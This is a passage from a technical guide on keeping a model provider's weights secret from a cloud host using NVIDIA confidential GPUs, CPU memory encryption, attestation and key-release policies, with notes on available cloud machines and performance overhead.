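Protected PCIe also needs GPU firmware 96.00.BC.00.01, driver 570 and CUDA 12.8 (NVIDIA's programming platform), or later versions of each. The host installs the firmware, so the provider should ask which version it uses before signing a contract. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s, but its firmware was an earlier version, so they could test the mode on only one GPU at a time.

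Blackwell adds NVLink encryption. In Gu and colleagues' description of the general method, each pair of GPUs shares a key. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it to unprotected GPU memory. The receiving GPU copies it from there and decrypts it into its own protected memory. NVIDIA lists the feature for up to all eight GPUs on an HGX B200 or HGX B300 server board, with either Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP on the CPU.

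NVLink encryption uses some of the links' bandwidth. Confidential mode also disables multicast, in which an NVSwitch copies one GPU's message to several others, so software that relies on multicast needs another method. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the encryption on eight B200s under Intel TDX. Their test confirms that the feature works on a real server, but not that the encryption is secure, because they measured only its speed.

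| Hardware | GPUs per confidential VM | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic | Total GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, single | 1 | Encrypted | None | 80 or 94 GB |
| H100s in Protected PCIe mode | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Up to 640 GB |
| HGX B200 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 1,464 GB usable |
| HGX B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 2,304 GB nominal |

For the trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, the provider should therefore look for an HGX B200 or B300.

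### When the model needs a second server

NVLink encryption stops at the edge of the server. On ordinary machines, GPUs in different servers exchange data through GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. Confidential mode blocks this, as Asad and Grunseid point out, so the data has to take a detour through both CPUs:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data with its session key and puts it in the staging buffer.
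2. The confidential VM decrypts the data in its private memory, encrypts it again for the network and sends it.
3. The confidential VM on the other server decrypts the data, encrypts it with the receiving GPU's session key and puts it in its own staging buffer.
4. The receiving GPU fetches the data and decrypts it.

The provider has to encrypt network traffic itself, because a GPU's session keys protect data only between that GPU and its confidential VM. Software written for a private cluster may send this traffic unencrypted, which would let the host read it from its own network.

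The detour is also slow. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on one GPU's encrypted PCIe link in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another. In the second test, the link reached 51.6 GB per second with confidential mode off. Extra CPU cores don't help, because only one core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so the estimate that follows uses their faster result.

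The provider can keep the traffic small by putting half of the model's layers on each server. Only the output of the last layer on the first server has to cross the network to the second. An output of 16,384 two-byte numbers is about 33 KB per token. At 10,000 tokens per second, that is about a third of a gigabyte per second, which even the slow route can carry. Dividing every layer between the two servers would be much worse, since the GPUs would have to exchange results across the network, and wait for them, in each layer.

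Large services often use one group of GPUs to read prompts and another to write the answers, so each conversation's whole key-value cache has to move between the groups. In the example above, a prompt of 100,000 tokens produces a cache of 16.4 GB. If the groups are on different servers, sending the cache out through one GPU's PCIe link would take at least 1.6 seconds, or 0.2 seconds if the cache is spread evenly over eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid expect this arrangement to be harder to build in confidential mode, but they don't quantify the overhead.

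### Trusted I/O

NVIDIA plans to replace the staging buffer on Blackwell with a method generally called trusted I/O. Its central standard, TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), defines how a device can join a confidential VM. Intel's CPU technology for trusted I/O is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

Gu and colleagues describe how a confidential VM would admit a GPU. The TEE Security Manager, a trusted component on the CPU side, connects to its counterpart in the GPU over SPDM, the protocol that the GPU and driver already use to agree on keys. It checks the GPU's identity and firmware hashes and passes the evidence to the confidential VM, which makes the final decision. The PCIe link encryption follows the IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) standard, and a bit in each packet marks whether it belongs to a trusted exchange.

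The IOMMU, the part of the CPU that controls which memory each device can reach, limits the GPU to the private memory of the VM that admitted it. With TDX Connect, Intel's TDX module manages the address translation that enforces this limit. With SEV-TIO, the IOMMU keeps a table of each device's security attributes.

Encrypting the link in hardware would improve security as well as speed. At present, NVIDIA's software has to select which data to encrypt before putting it in the staging buffer, and Gu and colleagues warn that it could miss some. Hardware encryption would remove most of that risk, but a GPU with faulty firmware could then read the confidential VM's private memory, including any secrets that never needed to go to the GPU. This adds little risk to the weights, since the GPU has to hold them unencrypted anyway.

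If the network card also supported TDISP, GPUs in different servers could again use GPUDirect RDMA inside the protected boundary. But Asad and Grunseid report in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support is not yet shipping for their setup, which uses version 595 of NVIDIA's driver and version 7.0.9 of the Linux kernel. A provider choosing machines now should plan around the staging buffer. If it expects to keep the servers for years, it could ask whether the CPUs, GPUs, PCIe switches and network cards will support TDISP later.

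### Racks with 72 GPUs

Providers of very large models can avoid much of the traffic between servers by using rack-scale systems. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 each connect 72 Blackwell GPUs over NVLink, and Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 of the next-generation Rubin GPUs. Even at two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up only a small part of such a rack's GPU memory.

These racks use NVIDIA's own Arm-based CPUs, called Grace in the two Blackwell systems and Vera in the Rubin system, so neither Intel's TDX nor AMD's SEV-SNP can protect the CPU's memory. NVIDIA's 2026 list of Blackwell products with confidential mode includes the HGX B200, the HGX B300 and the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller GPU, but neither of the two Blackwell racks.

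That began to change in October 2026. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Confidential Bare Metal, a new NVIDIA product for developers of frontier models who want to use dedicated servers owned by someone else. It relies on hardware isolation and cryptographic attestation. On a bare-metal server, the customer's software runs directly on the machine, without a hypervisor from the host.

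According to *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*, an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, Google will be among the first clouds to offer NVIDIA's confidential computing for a whole rack. The article's example is the A4X Max, a bare-metal machine built on GB300 NVL72, but it does not say what protects the CPU's memory in that machine. Google also planned to make its Vera Rubin machine, the A5X, generally available in Europe in November, but the article does not mention confidential mode for the A5X.

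The weights may pass through the Grace CPU's memory unencrypted on their way to the GPUs. Removing the host's hypervisor takes away the easiest way to read them there, but the host still has the server's management controller and physical access to the machine, and it may control the boot firmware. Before putting weights on a 72-GPU rack, a provider should ask NVIDIA and the host what keeps the management controller out of Grace's memory, whether the encryption covers NVLink traffic among all the GPUs, and which parts of the rack the attestation covers.

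### What Azure and Google Cloud sell

A March 2026 copy of Microsoft's list of confidential GPU machines has one entry, the NCCads H100 v5 series. According to Microsoft's specifications, it comes in one size, with one 94 GB H100, 40 processor cores and 320 GiB of system memory. In October 2026, Microsoft's confidential-computing blog still presented this series as Azure's confidential GPU offer. Microsoft also describes an Azure Blackwell machine in preview, with one or two RTX PRO 6000s and an Intel CPU, but it is not on the March list.

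Google Cloud offers two confidential VM types with GPUs. The a3-highgpu-1g combines one H100 with Intel TDX, and the g4-standard-48 combines one RTX PRO 6000 with AMD's memory encryption. The G4 is the only Blackwell machine in Google's *Supported configurations*, as of September 2026.

| Machine | GPU | CPU protection | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCC40ads H100 v5 | 1 H100, 94 GB | AMD SEV-SNP | West Europe, Central US, East US 2, South Central US | General release |
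| Google a3-highgpu-1g | 1 H100, 80 GB | Intel TDX | One zone each in europe-west4, us-central1 and us-east5 | General release since July 2025 |
| Google g4-standard-48 | 1 RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | AMD SEV | 36 zones in Asia, Europe and the US | Preview from June 2026; general release announced in October |

NVIDIA's *Now in General Availability* lists two regions for Azure's machine at its general release. The longer list of regions comes from Cloud Mercato, a price-comparison site, whose April 2026 prices range from $6.98 an hour in East US 2 to $10.74 in West Europe. The dates for Google's machines come from Google Cloud's release notes, except the date of the October announcement, which comes from ServerNews. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* names the same three zones for the A3.

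The G4 is the easier of Google's two machines to get, but its CPU protection is weaker against a hostile host. Google's documentation lists AMD SEV for the G4, and SEV-SNP only for a machine type without GPUs. SEV encrypts a virtual machine's memory, but it does not stop a hostile hypervisor from moving encrypted pages or replacing them with older ones. This tampering can sometimes trick the virtual machine into sending out its own decrypted data. AMD added SEV-SNP to prevent it, and NVIDIA's description of attestation for Blackwell lists SEV-SNP and TDX as the CPU technologies. A provider that wants to keep its weights from Google should therefore prefer the A3, despite its older GPU.

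The A3 is hard to use for a permanent service. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, Google offers it only as a spot machine, which Google can take back at short notice, or through "flex-start", where the customer waits for capacity and then keeps the machine for a limited time. Customers can't reserve it in advance. Google also doesn't allow virtual machines with TDX, such as this one, on sole-tenant servers, which are each set aside for one customer. RAND's SL3 requires machines that no other organisation shares, and SL4 adds confidential computing, so a provider can't meet both requirements with the A3.

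Azure's machine does not support live migration or memory-preserving updates. If Microsoft has to move or restart it for maintenance, the provider must pass attestation again to get the key and then reload the model.

None of the three machines can hold the trillion-parameter model. Eleven of Azure's could hold the weights with 34 GB to spare, but each has a network connection of only 40 gigabits (5 GB) per second, while an H100 in an eight-GPU server can send 450 GB per second over NVLink. Google's confidential GPU machines don't support clusters for work that spans several machines, so the model can't be split across them.

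A provider with a model of this size could instead ask a host for a complete HGX B200 server as bare metal. It could then install its own hypervisor and create the confidential VM itself, much as Asad and Grunseid set up their test server. It would still need the host to enable TDX or SEV-SNP in the server's firmware settings and to install suitable GPU firmware. NVIDIA's new bare-metal product may make such contracts more common.

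### Amazon's servers and chips from other makers

Amazon's alternative is its own Nitro System, with which the provider still has to trust Amazon.

NVIDIA's confidential mode is built into its own chips and firmware, so it can't protect a model that runs on Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). According to Google's September documentation, customers can't attach TPUs to its confidential VMs. But in November 2026, AMD announced that its processors would run the host side of TPU 8tx, which AMD calls the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. In IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026), a Google manager promises that data and intellectual property will stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure".

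This promise has the same limit as Nitro for a provider that wants protection from Google. Although AMD makes the CPU, the weights must be readable on the TPU while the model runs, and Google designs that chip.

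## Verifying the machine and releasing the decryption key

A provider that has rented a suitable machine still has to verify it before the key broker releases the key to the weights. Attestation has to rule out three attacks by the host. The host could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential VMs, points out that the host could also change the provider's code before loading it or run a different program that poses as the right one.

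### The exchange between the broker and the machine

When the exchange begins, the encrypted weights file is already in the host's storage. In NVIDIA's reference design, a program inside the confidential VM asks an external key broker for the decryption key. The full exchange has five steps:

1. The host starts the confidential VM from the provider's image. A program inside the VM generates a new key pair and contacts the broker, which replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
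2. The CPU signs a report with the hash of what it started and a short field that the VM can fill in. The VM fills it with a hash of the nonce and its new public key.
3. The VM passes the nonce to the GPU, which signs a report on its own firmware and settings.
4. A verifier checks both signatures and the certificates behind them, asks whether the manufacturers have revoked any, and compares the reported hashes with the reference measurements.
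5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' key with the VM's public key. Only the VM has the private key that decrypts it.

The host takes part in most of these steps because it chooses which image to start and carries every message to and from the VM. But if it starts a different image, the hash in the CPU's report changes. If it replays the answers from an earlier start, they contain the wrong nonce. If it replaces the VM's public key with its own, the key no longer matches the hash that the CPU signed.

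*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a design for parties that distrust each other, also relies on a fresh nonce and a key pair generated inside the VM.

The host must have no part in step 4, or in the broker's share of steps 1 and 5. If the broker ran on an ordinary machine in the host's data centre, the host could read the weights' decryption key from its memory. The provider can run the broker in its own building or inside another confidential VM. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) runs its key service in a confidential VM, and users attest the service before giving it any keys. If the broker's VM also runs on the host's hardware, though, an attack that compromises the serving machine will probably compromise the broker too.

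### How the CPU's report gets its signature

On a server with Intel TDX, the confidential VM first requests a report from the TDX module, Intel's software layer that keeps the hypervisor out of confidential VMs. The VM then passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, a small protected program that runs on the same server but outside the VM. As Schambach and colleagues describe, this enclave signs the report with an attestation key, which Intel has certified through another key specific to that CPU. The signed result is a "quote", which the verifier checks against certificates from Intel's online service.

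The host starts the Quoting Enclave and can stop it, but should not be able to read its key or make the enclave sign a forged report. Otherwise the quote is worthless, because a host that stole an attestation key could sign a quote for a VM that doesn't exist.

AMD's arrangement is simpler because a security processor built into the CPU signs the report directly. With either manufacturer, the signature covers the VM as it was at launch, and the CPU does not monitor what the software does afterwards.

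### The GPU's keys and certificates

NVIDIA fuses a private key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. Gu and colleagues, who intercepted the H100's attestation reports and certificates, call it the Device Identity Key. The GPU signs its reports with the private half of a second key pair, called the attestation key. It derives this pair at startup by mixing the fused secret with hashes of certain firmware. The Device Identity Key signs the public half of the attestation key.

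The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation Certificate | GPU | This attestation key belongs to this GPU |
| Device Identity Certificate | GPU | NVIDIA made this GPU |
| Provisioner Certificate | Driver | This NVIDIA authority may certify GPUs |
| Model Certificate | Driver | Connects the provisioner to the root |
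| Root Certificate | Driver, then replaced | The starting point, which NVIDIA signs itself |

The verifier discards the root certificate that the driver supplies and uses its own copy. Otherwise, an attacker with a tampered driver could create a false root and use it to issue a full chain of false certificates. The verifier also uses OCSP, a standard protocol, to check with NVIDIA's revocation service whether the certificates in the chain are still valid.

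If the verifier runs inside the confidential VM, its queries to NVIDIA travel over the host's network. The host can't forge NVIDIA's signed responses, but it can block them. The verifier must therefore fail the check if it gets no response. Otherwise, the host could use a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked.

### The 64 measurement records

After checking the certificates, the verifier requests the GPU's report. Gu and colleagues found that the report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and two fields describing the hash. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware.

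The verifier uses these two version names to download the matching reference files from NVIDIA. Each file lists the permitted hashes and has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier checks against a second, locally stored root certificate. It then compares every record in the report with the permitted hashes, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

The verifier fetches the reference file for whichever version the GPU reports running. An old VBIOS with a known flaw therefore matches its own reference file and passes, unless NVIDIA has revoked that file's certificate. To block such versions, the provider has to set a minimum version itself.

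Sources differ on whether the GPU's session keys are set up before or after attestation. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases them only after the attestation chain validates. Gu and colleagues found that the key exchange happens earlier, while the GPU is starting, and write that after a successful check the user "can choose" to switch the GPU to the READY state. Their account is based on the driver's code and is probably the accurate one for the H100, which would mean that software in the VM decides whether to trust the GPU. Red Hat (2026) lists attestation before use among the conditions for bringing a GPU into the CPU's trust boundary, and the provider's image has to enforce that order.

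### NVIDIA's service or a local verifier

The provider can send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or check it with its own copy of NVIDIA's open-source tools. The remote service saves work and, according to NVIDIA, checks the CPU's measurements together with the GPU's report. But NVIDIA cannot know which guest image the provider means to run, so the provider still has to compare the image's hash with its own list.

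Using NVIDIA's attestation service gives NVIDIA little extra ability to harm the provider, since NVIDIA already makes the GPU's keys and firmware. But an attacker who broke into the service could approve a machine that should fail verification, and an outage could stop the provider from starting its model anywhere. NVIDIA would also learn when the provider starts the model and on which GPUs.

A local verifier avoids some of this, but it still needs NVIDIA's root certificates, reference files and revocation responses. The provider can store the reference files in advance, but the revocation responses must be fresh.

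In the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, the local verifier runs inside the confidential VM. The provider then learns only that a program on the host's machine approved the GPU, and it can trust that approval only after the CPU's report has shown that the program is the right one. A provider of valuable weights does better to send the GPU's raw report to its broker and check it there. The verifier inside the VM is still useful for rejecting a bad GPU before any data reaches it.

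### Which GPU serves which virtual machine

A valid GPU report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode received the broker's nonce. It does not show which virtual machine that GPU is attached to. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that researchers exploited this gap in an attack called TEE.fail, which also used stolen CPU attestation keys. They used a report from their own GPU to impersonate one that the victim believed was protected.

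A host could try a similar attack without a stolen key by attaching an ordinary GPU to the provider's confidential VM and keeping a genuine confidential GPU in another server. When the nonce arrives, the host passes it to the confidential GPU and returns the signed report. The CPU and GPU reports are both valid because the VM and the confidential GPU are genuine. If the broker checks nothing else, it releases the key, and the VM loads the weights into the ordinary GPU's memory, which the host can read.

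The software in the VM is the main defence. The driver exchanges keys with the attached GPU and checks its certificate, so an image that accepts only confidential GPUs should refuse an ordinary one. The image must also get the report directly from the same GPU that the driver exchanged keys with, not through a helper program that the host can redirect. It must repeat the check if another GPU replaces the first, because the host can reassign GPUs at any time.

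*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one way to connect the two reports. The VM collects the GPU evidence first and puts it, together with data about the machine, in the user-data field of the TDX quote. The field holds only 64 bytes, enough for a hash. The host can't swap the GPU report afterwards without invalidating Intel's signature. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential clusters, also puts the GPU's evidence into the machine's combined report, and one service verifies both parts.

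Nesting proves that the approved software in the VM received this GPU report, but the GPU has signed nothing about the VM. Stronger binding would require the GPU to include in its report a hash of the key exchange it completed with the driver. The VM would put the same hash in the CPU's report, and the broker would compare the two. A GPU in another server would have completed a different exchange, so its hash would differ. Trusted I/O could provide this kind of binding in hardware.

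None of these methods helps if the host can forge the CPU's report, because it can then put any hash in the user-data field. The host could also get the weights without borrowing a GPU report. It could attach a real confidential GPU to a fake confidential VM, pass every GPU check, and read the weights' decryption key from the VM's memory.

### Microsoft's and Google's own attestation services

Azure and Google Cloud both offer to do most of the work of verifying the machine and releasing the key for their customers. This is convenient and reasonable for a hospital that fears hackers. But a model provider that wants protection from Microsoft or Google has to find out which of the checks ultimately rely on that company's signature.

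In an Azure confidential VM, Microsoft runs its own firmware layer, called a paravisor, inside the protected VM with more privileges than the guest operating system. The paravisor contains a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records and signs the hash of each boot stage. On Azure's H100 machine, the AMD processor signs a report on the paravisor and the virtual TPM's key. The virtual TPM then signs the hashes of the provider's boot loader and kernel.

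AMD's report attests to Microsoft's layer, the paravisor, which in turn attests to the provider's image. A compromised paravisor could report false hashes and read the weights' key, because it has access to the guest's memory. Any change to the paravisor would alter the hash in AMD's report, but the provider notices this only if it has a reference hash obtained independently of Microsoft. Microsoft published the source code of one such paravisor, OpenHCL, in 2024, and the provider can use it to compute a reference hash if Microsoft's build is reproducible.

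Microsoft Azure Attestation checks this evidence and issues a signed token. Azure's Key Vault Premium and Managed HSM can store an encryption key with a release policy and release the key when they receive a token that satisfies the policy. If Microsoft is the adversary, then the adversary issues the token, checks it and stores the key. The hardware security modules in these vaults are designed to keep keys from administrators, but the model provider again has to trust Microsoft to run them as described.

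*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026), a draft for an internet standard, defines a combined attestation result for an Intel TDX virtual machine and one or more NVIDIA GPUs in Azure. The draft requires all components to be cryptographically bound before they receive a key, which addresses the substitution of one GPU for another. A common format would make it easier to use different verifiers but would not make Microsoft's verifier independent of Microsoft.

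The provider can verify Google's A3 machine more directly, because its confidential VM can obtain a quote that leads back to Intel and can be checked without Google's attestation service. Google still supplies the virtual firmware that starts the VM, so the provider also needs a trustworthy reference hash for that firmware. Rezabek and colleagues (2026) point out that Google signs the certificates for its virtual TPMs, so relying on evidence from one means trusting Google. Attestation on the G4 machine, which has AMD's older SEV, depends on this virtual TPM, which is another reason to prefer the A3.

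| Host's component or service | What the provider should do if the host is the adversary |
|---|---|
| Azure's paravisor and virtual TPM | Reproduce the binary and pin its hash, or accept that it trusts Microsoft |
| Microsoft Azure Attestation | Replace it with its own or a third party's verifier |
| Azure Key Vault and Managed HSM | Replace them with a key broker outside Azure |
| Google's virtual firmware | Pin a hash that it has checked independently |
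| Google's attestation service and virtual TPM | Check the Intel quote directly |

Several companies sell replacement attestation services. Intel (2026) offers Intel Trust Authority, which attests a confidential VM and its NVIDIA GPUs together and supports the H100 and the B200. A provider on a TDX machine already trusts Intel, so using this service doesn't require trusting another company. Spectro Cloud, which manages GPU servers for its customers, uses the security company Fortanix both to attest workloads and to release keys. The provider should ask any such company where its service runs, because a broker in the host's own data centre may not be independent of the host.

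### A sample release policy

The broker needs precise conditions for releasing the key. The following policy would suit a trillion-parameter model on one HGX B300 server with Intel TDX. The GPU versions are those NVIDIA used in its B300 benchmark.

| Condition | Sample requirement |
|---|---|
| Guest image | One approved hash, covering virtual firmware, kernel, boot options, disk and serving software |
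| Debugging | Off in the confidential VM; GPUs in full confidential mode |
| Minimum firmware | Current TDX module and CPU microcode; VBIOS 97.10.64.00.0C; driver 595.71.05 |
| GPU count | Eight reports from eight different GPUs |
| Machine identities | The CPUs and GPUs of one listed server |
| Key lifetime | One start; renewal every hour; erase the key and weights after a missed renewal |

Without the first condition, the host can write a program that saves the weights and start it in a genuine confidential VM, and every signature would be correct. The hash also has to cover everything that runs near the weights. This is hard on Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs in containers across a group of machines. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the CPU measures a machine at launch, before anyone knows which containers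 it will run. Two different containers on the same machine therefore present the same attestation, and either could fetch the other's key. Confidential AI's system identifies each workload separately, and the broker refuses a container with a different image or different start options.

An approved image can also allow remote access. Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential VM and act there with full privileges. If the host manages the cluster, that administrator works for the host. Their system gives keys only to the attested application and disables memory dumps in the guest. A provider can also remove remote command-line access from the image.

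The condition on debugging is necessary because Intel and AMD CPUs can both start a confidential VM in a debug mode that lets the hypervisor read its memory. The CPU still signs a valid report, which records the debug setting, but a broker that doesn't check it will send the key to a machine whose memory the hypervisor can read. The GPU's mode needs a separate check. Chutes, a company that rents out GPU computing, warns that some services present a valid CPU quote while the GPU and its memory are outside the protected boundary. Whoever controls the host can then read the weights.

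If the policy sets no minimum firmware version, the host can install an old one with a published flaw, pass attestation and then exploit the flaw. The manufacturers' own checks may not prevent this in time. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the SGX.Fail research project found in 2022 that some vulnerable Intel platforms still attested as trusted months after their flaws became public.

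The broker must count the GPU reports to detect a server with seven protected GPUs and one ordinary one. At one byte per parameter, the ordinary GPU would receive about 125 GB of the trillion-parameter model, an eighth of the weights. The broker must also check that each report has a different device certificate, since one genuine GPU could otherwise sign all eight.

If machine identities are left out, the host can run the approved image on any genuine machine, including one in a laboratory with measuring equipment. Rezabek (2025) explains in *Proof of Cloud* that attestation certifies which code runs, but not where it runs. His solution ties the VM's report to evidence from a TPM that the cloud company vouches for, so the customer can tell that both come from the same server. This stops an outsider from redirecting the attestation to his own machine, but it does not protect against the cloud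 company, because that company vouches for the location.

A provider that distrusts the host needs its own list of trusted servers. It could inspect a dedicated server on delivery, record the device certificates of its GPUs and the platform identities of its CPUs, and seal the case. An attacker could then not pass attestation with a key stolen from a server outside the list. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, rightly distinguishes proof of what software runs from proof of a machine's physical integrity. A listed server produces the same attestation after someone has opened it, so the provider would also need seals, cameras or repeated visits. Such a list is also impractical for ordinary cloud machines, because the host places each VM on whichever server is free.

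The last condition limits how long a successful check remains valid. Attestation describes the machine at one moment, but serving software may run for months. Without an expiry date, a host could avoid restarting the VM and keep running an old image long after the provider had found a flaw in it.

### Firmware updates and revocation

Each update changes the hashes, so the provider has to approve it before the host installs it. The provider first tests the new version on a spare machine and adds its hashes to the policy. The host then updates the servers a few at a time. Each server has to attest again and reload the model after its update. Once all the servers are updated, the provider removes the old version's hashes from the policy.

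The broker accepts both the old and new versions for a while, and the host decides how quickly to update its servers. If the old version has a serious flaw, the provider can stop accepting it at once, but then no server can load the model until the host has updated that server. A provider should agree on a deadline for urgent updates in its contract and keep enough capacity with another host to serve the model in the meantime.

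A GPU's attestation key depends on its firmware, so a firmware update can change the key. The list of machine identities should therefore contain the GPUs' Device Identity Certificates, which stay the same.

A manufacturer revokes a certificate when it learns that a key has leaked or that a product can no longer be trusted. After that, a verifier that checks for revocation rejects the machine. This stops the broker from sending the machine more keys, but it can't recall a key already sent. If the host obtained the weights' key, it can copy the encrypted file from its own storage service and decrypt it on a machine that never contacts the broker. Encrypting the file again under a new key doesn't affect the old copy, so a new key protects only weights that the host can't already read, such as the next version of the model.

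Renewal reduces the risk that a machine keeps serving after the provider has withdrawn its approval. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, each confidential VM proves its state again about every 72 minutes. This is far too slow to stop a theft, since the host could copy the weights in minutes. Renewal also relies on the guest software to erase the weights after a missed deadline, but the host controls when that software runs and can prevent the erasure by pausing the VM just before the deadline. The weights then remain in GPU memory for as long as the host keeps the power on, still behind the GPU's firewall but with unlimited time for an attack.

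### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published an open format for such policies, the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and 91 public tests. OPAQUE designed it for providers that send their weights to a customer's own servers. The same format can apply to a cloud host, which also runs the hardware and might want more access than the provider grants.

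The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights, lists the approved hashes of the serving software, and specifies the evidence required from the hardware. It is signed by both the builder, here the model provider, and the custodian, which runs the key broker. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains that the broker must store the identity of the approved manifest in advance. If it accepted whatever manifest came with a request, an attacker could write one and validly sign it with his own keys. For the same reason, a provider that doesn't trust its host can't let the host be the custodian.

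The release follows the five steps above, except that the broker requests GPU evidence only where the manifest requires it. The specification also requires regular renewal, and software that misses a renewal must stop serving and erase its key. Siddique adds that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key has left memory, so the provider has to build and test its own way of erasing the key.

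Siddique demonstrated the decision with a small example in version 0.28.2 of the kit. The broker released a placeholder key to a program with an approved hash and refused a modified program because its hash was not on the manifest's list. Both requests used made-up attestation evidence, and the example ran in one ordinary process without a model or protected hardware.

The kit passes all 91 tests, which cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, the handling of the key during operation, and the record of models derived from other models. The tests check the logic of OPAQUE's reference software, using test certificates in place of Intel's and AMD's, and do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence. OPAQUE wrote both the tests and the software, so passing them is not an independent certification.

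OPAQUE also says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. Help Net Security's wording doesn't make clear whether any of these runs tied a particular GPU to a particular VM. A provider that wants to use the format should therefore test it on the type of server it will rent, checking that the broker refuses a report borrowed from another GPU, an old VBIOS, a VM in debug mode and a revoked certificate. Even a broker that passes these tests will accept a forged report if the host has extracted the signing key from the hardware, because the signature is valid.

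## What confidential mode costs in speed, and how to reduce it

With well-tuned software, confidential mode usually lowers a server's throughput (tokens produced per second) by a few per cent. With unmodified software, the loss is often a third or more. The GPU's own arithmetic is hardly affected in either case. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a large matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The server loses time in communication between the CPU and GPU and between GPUs.

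### The paired B200 measurements

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models from the same disks on the same eight-GPU server, with and without protection. The protected runs used GPU confidential mode together with an Intel TDX confidential VM, so their figures also include any slowdown from protecting the CPU's memory. Their company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing and benefits from reporting small slowdowns, but they also published unfavorable results.

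| Test on B200 GPUs | Overhead |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, patched software, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, patched software, 2,048-token answers | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| Eight GPUs, patched software, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| One GPU, unpatched software | 34 to 39% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10 to 13% |

A provider that needs 100 ordinary servers would need about 103 at a 3% loss, 117 at 14.4% and 164 at 39%.

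The first row describes a favourable case. When Asad and Grunseid varied the lengths of prompts and answers on the same patched GPU, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Most of their eight-GPU results come from single runs, which varied by about two percentage points. The figures in the second and third rows are more reliable because Asad and Grunseid repeated those tests five times in each mode.

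### Twelve microseconds per command

A GPU waits for the CPU to send it commands, such as multiplying two matrices or copying a block of data. In confidential mode, these commands are encrypted and take longer to send. Asad and Grunseid timed them with a small test program that contained no serving software. One command took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on.

This adds up because the server generates text in steps, each of which adds one token to every answer in progress. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on one B200 with vLLM, a widely used serving program. It handled eight requests at once and sent about 185 commands per step:

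185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

A step took 4.51 ms with the mode off, so it should take about 6.7 ms with the mode on, and the measured time was 6.79 ms. This agreement may be partly circular, since the paper also gets 185 by dividing the measured delay by 12 microseconds. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

Twelve microseconds is at the low end of the measurements. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that a command on a B300 took 26 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 7.4 without it. They work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models for customers on confidential machines. Asad and Grunseid call 12 a floor, and they measured about 31 microseconds per command when all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential VM.

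CUDA graphs, a feature of NVIDIA's programming platform, remove most of this slowdown. The software records a sequence of commands once, stores it on the GPU, and replays it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a program that imitates a language model and sends 181 commands per step.

| How the program sends its commands | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.64 ms per step | 6.36 ms per step |
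| As one recorded graph | 2.50 ms per step | 2.59 ms per step |

The graph reduced the extra time from 3.7 ms to 0.09 ms. But vLLM was already using CUDA graphs in the test where it lost a third of its throughput. It split the recording at every attention layer (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones), so it still had to send about 185 commands. A provider should therefore check how much of each step its software records, as well as whether CUDA graphs are on.

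Larger batches also help, because the extra time per step stays about the same while the step produces more tokens. Asad and Grunseid expect the extra time in the vLLM example to shrink to about 15% of the step time at the batch sizes of a busy service. The delay can almost disappear if the GPU has enough work queued that it never waits for the next command.

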